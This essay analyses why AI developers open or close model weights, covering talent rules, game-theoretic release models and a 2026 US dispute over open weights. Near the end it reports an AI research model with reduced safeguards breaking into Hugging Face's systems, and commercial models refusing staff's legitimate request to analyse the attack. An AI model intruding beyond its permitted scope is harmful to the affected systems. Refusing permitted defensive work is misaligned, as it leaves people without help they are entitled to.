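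The available data don't yet show whether this is happening. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but that figure covers people from all countries, and the fall began long before Beijing's restrictions on private firms. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, reports that 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States in 2025 for every one who made the opposite journey. It also says the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners. The United States can therefore still have many Chinese researchers even if few new ones arrive.

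China also depends less on researchers who return from abroad than it once did. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Stopping such researchers from leaving keeps their know-how in China, but it also keeps them from learning from foreign laboratories, which could be a serious loss for a country that is still behind.

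### Position and the order of events

The Next Web connects China's travel restrictions with its progress in AI, citing Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, far less than in 2023. But by Epoch's estimates, the best open models, many of them Chinese, fell slightly further behind between October 2025 and May 2026, while Beijing was tightening the rules. The restrictions followed other events more closely. Reports about passports came after R1 made DeepSeek famous, and the wider rules came after Meta bought Manus. Foreign demand for Chinese engineers probably explains the timing better than the size of the gap does. A narrower gap increases that demand, so competitive position may still matter indirectly.

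Some of the measures companies use to guard know-how are more closely tied to their competitive position than others. Measures against distillation are closely tied to it, because nobody gains much by copying a weak model. Google limited publishing and OpenAI tightened security, each after a rival's success, which suggests that companies become more secretive when their lead is threatened. But employment contracts depend heavily on local law, and Anthropic tightened its security while it was behind.

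Beijing moved to guard its AI talent before it moved to restrict model weights. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports that the talks on limiting models followed the Manus order and other steps to keep AI in the country. The draft export rules did not come until October.

The leading American developers, by contrast, mostly guarded their weights before their know-how. OpenAI guarded its weights from GPT-3 on and its methods from GPT-4 on, and reportedly tightened internal security only in 2025. Google closed its best language models before it limited what its researchers could publish. A developer that keeps its weights closed usually protects the product first, then its know-how when rivals get close. One that publishes its weights has mainly its know-how left to protect, so it starts by guarding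 its researchers.

Guarding staff is weak evidence that a developer is about to stop publishing its model weights. DeepSeek was still publishing new weights in August 2026, seventeen months after the first reports about its employees' passports.

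## Is it competitive position, or something else, that makes developers close their models?

As a developer moves towards the lead, its models usually become more dangerous and cost more to train, and it usually attracts investors who expect a return. Any of these changes, rather than its competitive position, could be why it closes its models. To identify the cause, researchers need cases in which these explanations predict different decisions.

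### What the other explanations predict

If a developer closes its models because it fears misuse, its decisions should depend on what each model can do. It might publish an excellent translation model while it leads its competitors, and withhold a model that is good at hacking while it trails them. If competitive position drove its decisions, it would do the opposite in both cases. Anthropic's record favours the safety explanation, since the company guarded its weights just as closely when it was behind OpenAI.

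A developer that fears misuse should also limit who can pay for access to its model. A company that only wants to protect its sales will keep the weights and sell access to anyone who can pay. In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners through Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used this early access to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic gave up sales by delaying wider access, which a purely commercial motive can't easily explain, although a limited launch also requires fewer chips and advertises how powerful a model is.

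If training costs and investors' expectations drive the decision, a developer will close its models when it needs revenue, such as before it sells shares, whatever its competitive position. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business article, reports that by July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially for stock listings at valuations near a trillion dollars, and that these valuations rested on high prices for closed models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised 141 billion dollars by October, still held 131 billion, and had committed to about 800 billion in computing costs. Those commitments are about six times its cash, so it needs years of high revenue, which free copies of its best model would endanger.

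But Anthropic kept its first model closed in 2023, years before it filed for a listing. High costs also didn't stop Moonshot and Amazon from publishing very large models in 2026, though Moonshot tightened its licence to bring in money. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) points out that volunteers can give their labour to open source software, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity that train a model. If cost is what makes developers close their models, those with a rich parent or another business should stay open longest, as DeepSeek has.

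A shortage of chips, by contrast, favours publishing. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so letting other companies host the model saves Moonshot a lot of hardware. If the shortage is why Moonshot publishes, it would close its models once it had enough chips, even if its competitive position stayed the same. But Meta and Amazon published despite having plenty of chips, which is evidence against this as a general rule. A chip shortage better explains why some Chinese developers publish than why leading American developers don't.

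If legal risk drives the decision, developers should change course suddenly after a lawsuit or a government order, and equally ranked developers in different countries should choose differently. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6 after forcing Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Anthropic could obey because it had not published the weights, and a cautious company may withhold its weights to keep that ability. But officials can also interrupt the revenue from a hosted model with one order.

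Copyright adds a longer-lasting risk. Anyone with the weights can test whether a model will recite a copyrighted book, without the filters that a hosted service puts on its answers. Obsolete models carry this risk too, so if legal caution is the motive, a developer should keep even its oldest models closed.

New leaders may also change a developer's policy, but a new chief executive can't explain the reversals at Meta or OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg approved the open release of Llama, and he was still in charge when Meta introduced the closed Muse Spark in April 2026 and when it partly returned to open weights that August. Sam Altman led OpenAI both when it kept GPT-4's methods secret and when it published gpt-oss. New senior researchers might have contributed to Meta's reversals, since the company hired Shengjia Zhao and others from OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

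### Why safety and profit point the same way

Fear of misuse is the hardest of these explanations to separate from competition. Both motives give a developer the most reason to withhold a model when nobody else offers one as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes the developer's payoff as U = π − χJ, where π is the developer's profit, J is the harm from its release policy, and χ is the share of that harm the developer takes into account. A company that ignores harm to outsiders has a χ of 0, and one that treats all of it as its own loss has a χ of 1.

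Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model protects $500 million in sales and prevents $200 million in harm, while publishing it would bring $100 million in recruits and other business. Withholding is worth $500 million to a selfish company, which counts only the sales, and $700 million to a responsible one, which also counts the harm, so both withhold. Then another developer publishes an equal model. Customers and attackers can now use that one, so withholding protects only, say, $50 million in sales and prevents $20 million in harm. It is now worth $50 million to the selfish company and $70 million to the responsible one, less than the $100 million from publishing, so both publish. An observer who sees only their decisions can't tell which company is which.

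Which rivals matter depends on whether a developer closes its model to protect sales or to prevent misuse. Any equally capable rival model takes customers from the leader, but an open one is also available to attackers, whereas the developer of a closed one can still watch for them and cut them off. A developer that publishes as soon as closed rivals catch up is therefore probably thinking about sales, while one that waits for open models to catch up could have either motive.

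### Two models of when withholding helps

Two papers from 2026 calculate how the safety benefit of withholding depends on what other people already have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* considers a finished model useful for both attack and defence. If the developer withholds it, well-equipped attackers such as states still get a substitute at a random time, through theft, distillation or another developer's release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, also get substitutes, but more slowly. In the baseline case, attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

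The chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is 1 divided by the average waiting time. For the attackers, λ is 0.95, so the chance after one year is 39%. A release would then add 39% as much to their expected abilities as it would if they had no other source. If substitutes arrived twice as fast, the figure would be 15%. The figure for the defenders is 50%. But casual attackers, who have neither the money nor the skill to find a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a release even if states have many other sources.

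The paper then compares four release policies by their effect on society. Higher numbers are better, and the last column shows how often each policy came first as thirteen of the paper's assumptions varied.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline case | Best in this share of 2,048 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders get the model first, and the weights become public after 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% |
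| The weights become public at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| The developer keeps control of access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| The weights become public at once, with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the shares are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of inputs, and in only 7.7% with a narrower range. The direction of the effects is more useful than the exact shares. Control is best in 25.3% of cases when well-equipped attackers find substitutes slowest, and in 12.9% when they find them fastest. It is best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse does the least harm, and in 38.2% when it does the most. So good rival models weaken the safety case for withholding weights, but they don't remove it if casual attackers are the main danger.

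Landolt and colleagues treat the same problem as a game about software flaws, in which a developer decides how many weeks defenders will have a new AI model before attackers get it. The defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch. The estimates of how often each step succeeds are fairly weak evidence, because they come from asking five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, to judge published test results.

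In their results, giving both sides a better model hardly helps the defenders. When both move from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defenders' welfare improves from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defenders have Mythos Preview while the attackers have the older Claude Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47. The best head start for that pair of models is 24 weeks. It improves welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release, while the developer loses 1.2 from the delay, at an assumed rate of 0.05 a week. For each of the four pairs of successive models they studied, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of simulations.

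The head start works only if the new model is better than what attackers already have. If another developer had already published an equally good model, defenders would have no advantage, and the delay would hurt the developer without protecting anyone. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work, but this conclusion follows from their assumptions. The concern is also realistic. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so attackers could have an equally good open model at about the time a 168-day head start ended.

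A developer that cared only about public safety would therefore guard its models more closely as it pulled ahead of the open ones, and less closely as they caught up, which is also what the competitive explanation predicts. But Landolt and colleagues' game concerns when attackers get any access to a model, so it supports delaying a paid launch as much as delaying the release of the weights. A developer that sells a model to everyone on the first day and withholds only the weights can't justify that policy with their result.

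### The American dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 turned these questions into a political dispute in the United States. Three senior members of the Trump administration debated sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the Chinese advances were not an argument against openness, but that the country needed a national framework for testing new models quickly. An OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

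David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI czar and still advised him, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. He had long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter against early restrictions. Constantin (2026) reported that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points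 of failure.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by the company on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

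Amodei's safety argument is that developers can't easily put safeguards on open models, monitor their use or withdraw them. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

The administration backed off for the time being, but the argument continued. In August, Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture on a podcast where another investor, Gavin Baker, also criticised Anthropic. Amodei replied to Baker in a post, writing that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones, and that many of the rules it supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Sacks then said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers,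 and predicted that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) sided with Amodei on regulation and compared AI to the restaurant trade, where safety rules favour large chains somewhat but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

### Do the arguments follow the money?

Nvidia's view closely matches its interest in selling chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers if OpenAI and Anthropic come to rely on their own chips. Nvidia also plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years, according to 吕. Replit, which builds a coding service on other firms' models, told Forlini it would welcome price pressure from Chinese models. Microsoft's interests are more divided,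 because it is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also earns money when customers run open models in its cloud.

Anthropic's opposition to a ban on open-weight models goes against its commercial interest. Amodei opposes a ban even though he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. But the measures he does support would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic objects to much of what makes open models good. Masnick regards distillation as ordinary learning rather than theft. The exemptions for small companies only partly answer Sacks, because a start-up with a small training budget is no threat to Anthropic, and the developers whose open models come close to Claude would probably have to take the tests.

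Companies with similar businesses have also taken different positions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell closed models, but OpenAI and Google signed the letter and Anthropic didn't. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. A company's business position makes some views more likely but doesn't determine which it will hold.

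Even a perfect match between developers' arguments and their commercial interests would not refute the arguments. Amodei's claim that nobody can withdraw published weights is true whether or not it helps Anthropic's sales, and his opponents accept it in their letter. The belief may also have come before the business, since people who think open weights are dangerous will tend to found companies that don't publish them. Artzi, who thinks self-interest drives nearly everyone in the debate, still considers the safety argument valid. He compares an open model to a pistol left on the table and a closed one to a pistol locked in a cabinet with an imperfect lock.

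A speaker's interests matter more when outsiders can't check the claim, as with Anthropic's distillation figures. But anyone can look for evidence on whether open models help defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because the material looked like hacking, so the staff ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This supports the letter's argument about computer security, but it is one incident and has no bearing on Amodei's worry about biology, so both sides could be right about the field they emphasise.

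### Tests that could separate the causes

One test is to follow a single developer over time, which holds its country, founders and much of its culture constant. Anthropic moved from behind to ahead without changing its policy, so its rank can't have made it guard its weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 but kept Muse Spark closed when it was about the same measured distance from the frontier, so something other than that distance probably led Meta to change its policy. OpenAI's history is less helpful because its models became more dangerous, more expensive and more profitable between GPT-2 and GPT-4, while it was pulling ahead.

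Another test is whether developers publish their old models once rivals have published equally capable ones. Withholding such a model no longer keeps its abilities from attackers, and customers have little reason to pay extra for it, so a developer moved only by safety or by its lead would have no further reason to guard it. Yet OpenAI had not published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4 by August 2025, although Llama 3.1 had come within 71 days of the frontier a year earlier and so was well past the original GPT-4.

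Several explanations remain for OpenAI's choice. The old weights might reveal design ideas that OpenAI still uses or expose it to copyright claims, and some customers may still have been paying for GPT-4. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that a developer still benefits from subscriptions and usage data whether or not withholding protects anyone. OpenAI may also have thought that publishing an outdated model wasn't worth the effort. xAI publishes its old Grok models, so the practical obstacles can't be very large. The test is therefore better at showing that safety and rank aren't the only causes than at identifying the others.

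Decisions made just before and after a developer's rank changes would be the most useful evidence, because training costs, laws and ownership rarely change within a few days. The best case so far is Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed in the previous months but, within days of Kimi K3's launch, promised to publish Qwen3.8. Costs, laws and ownership don't explain that timing well. But Moonshot had also announced that K3's weights would soon be public, so withholding a similar model would no longer have kept that level of ability from attackers. A developer that had kept its models closed for fear of misuse could therefore have made the same reversal, though Alibaba doesn't seem to have given safety as its reason.

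With enough releases, researchers could compare models that scored slightly above the best open model with models that scored slightly below it. The two groups would be similar in cost, danger and legal risk. If developers kept the weights of the higher-scoring group closed far more often, the lead over open models would be the likely cause. There are currently too few such releases, and Epoch AI's margins of error are so wide that many models would be placed in the wrong group. Developers also choose when to release a model, and some may hurry or wait because they know where a rival stands.

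The most useful event for separating safety motives from commercial ones is a closed rival taking the lead, because it makes the old leader's model less exclusive without giving attackers any new weights. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, OpenAI kept its flagship models closed. A developer worried about misuse would do that, but so would a former leader that had many paying customers and expected to regain first place within months. The case therefore counts only against the simplest competitive explanation, that losing the lead is enough to make a developer publish.
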